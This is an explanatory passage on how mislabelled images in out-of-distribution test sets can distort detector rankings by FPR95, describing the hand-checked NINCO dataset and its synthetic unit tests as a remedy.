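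Such errors can also change which detector ranks first. A second detector might accept 25% of the real OOD images and only 60% of the mislabelled ones, perhaps because it rejects familiar objects in unusual surroundings. It would be worse than the first detector on both kinds of image, but its measured FPR95 of 32% would make it appear better.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 to avoid this problem, inspecting the images by hand to remove any with ImageNet objects. They also added synthetic "unit tests" for specific weaknesses, such as failing to reject the output of a broken camera sensor. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Results on older sets without such checks are harder to interpret, particularly when two detectors differ by only a few points.
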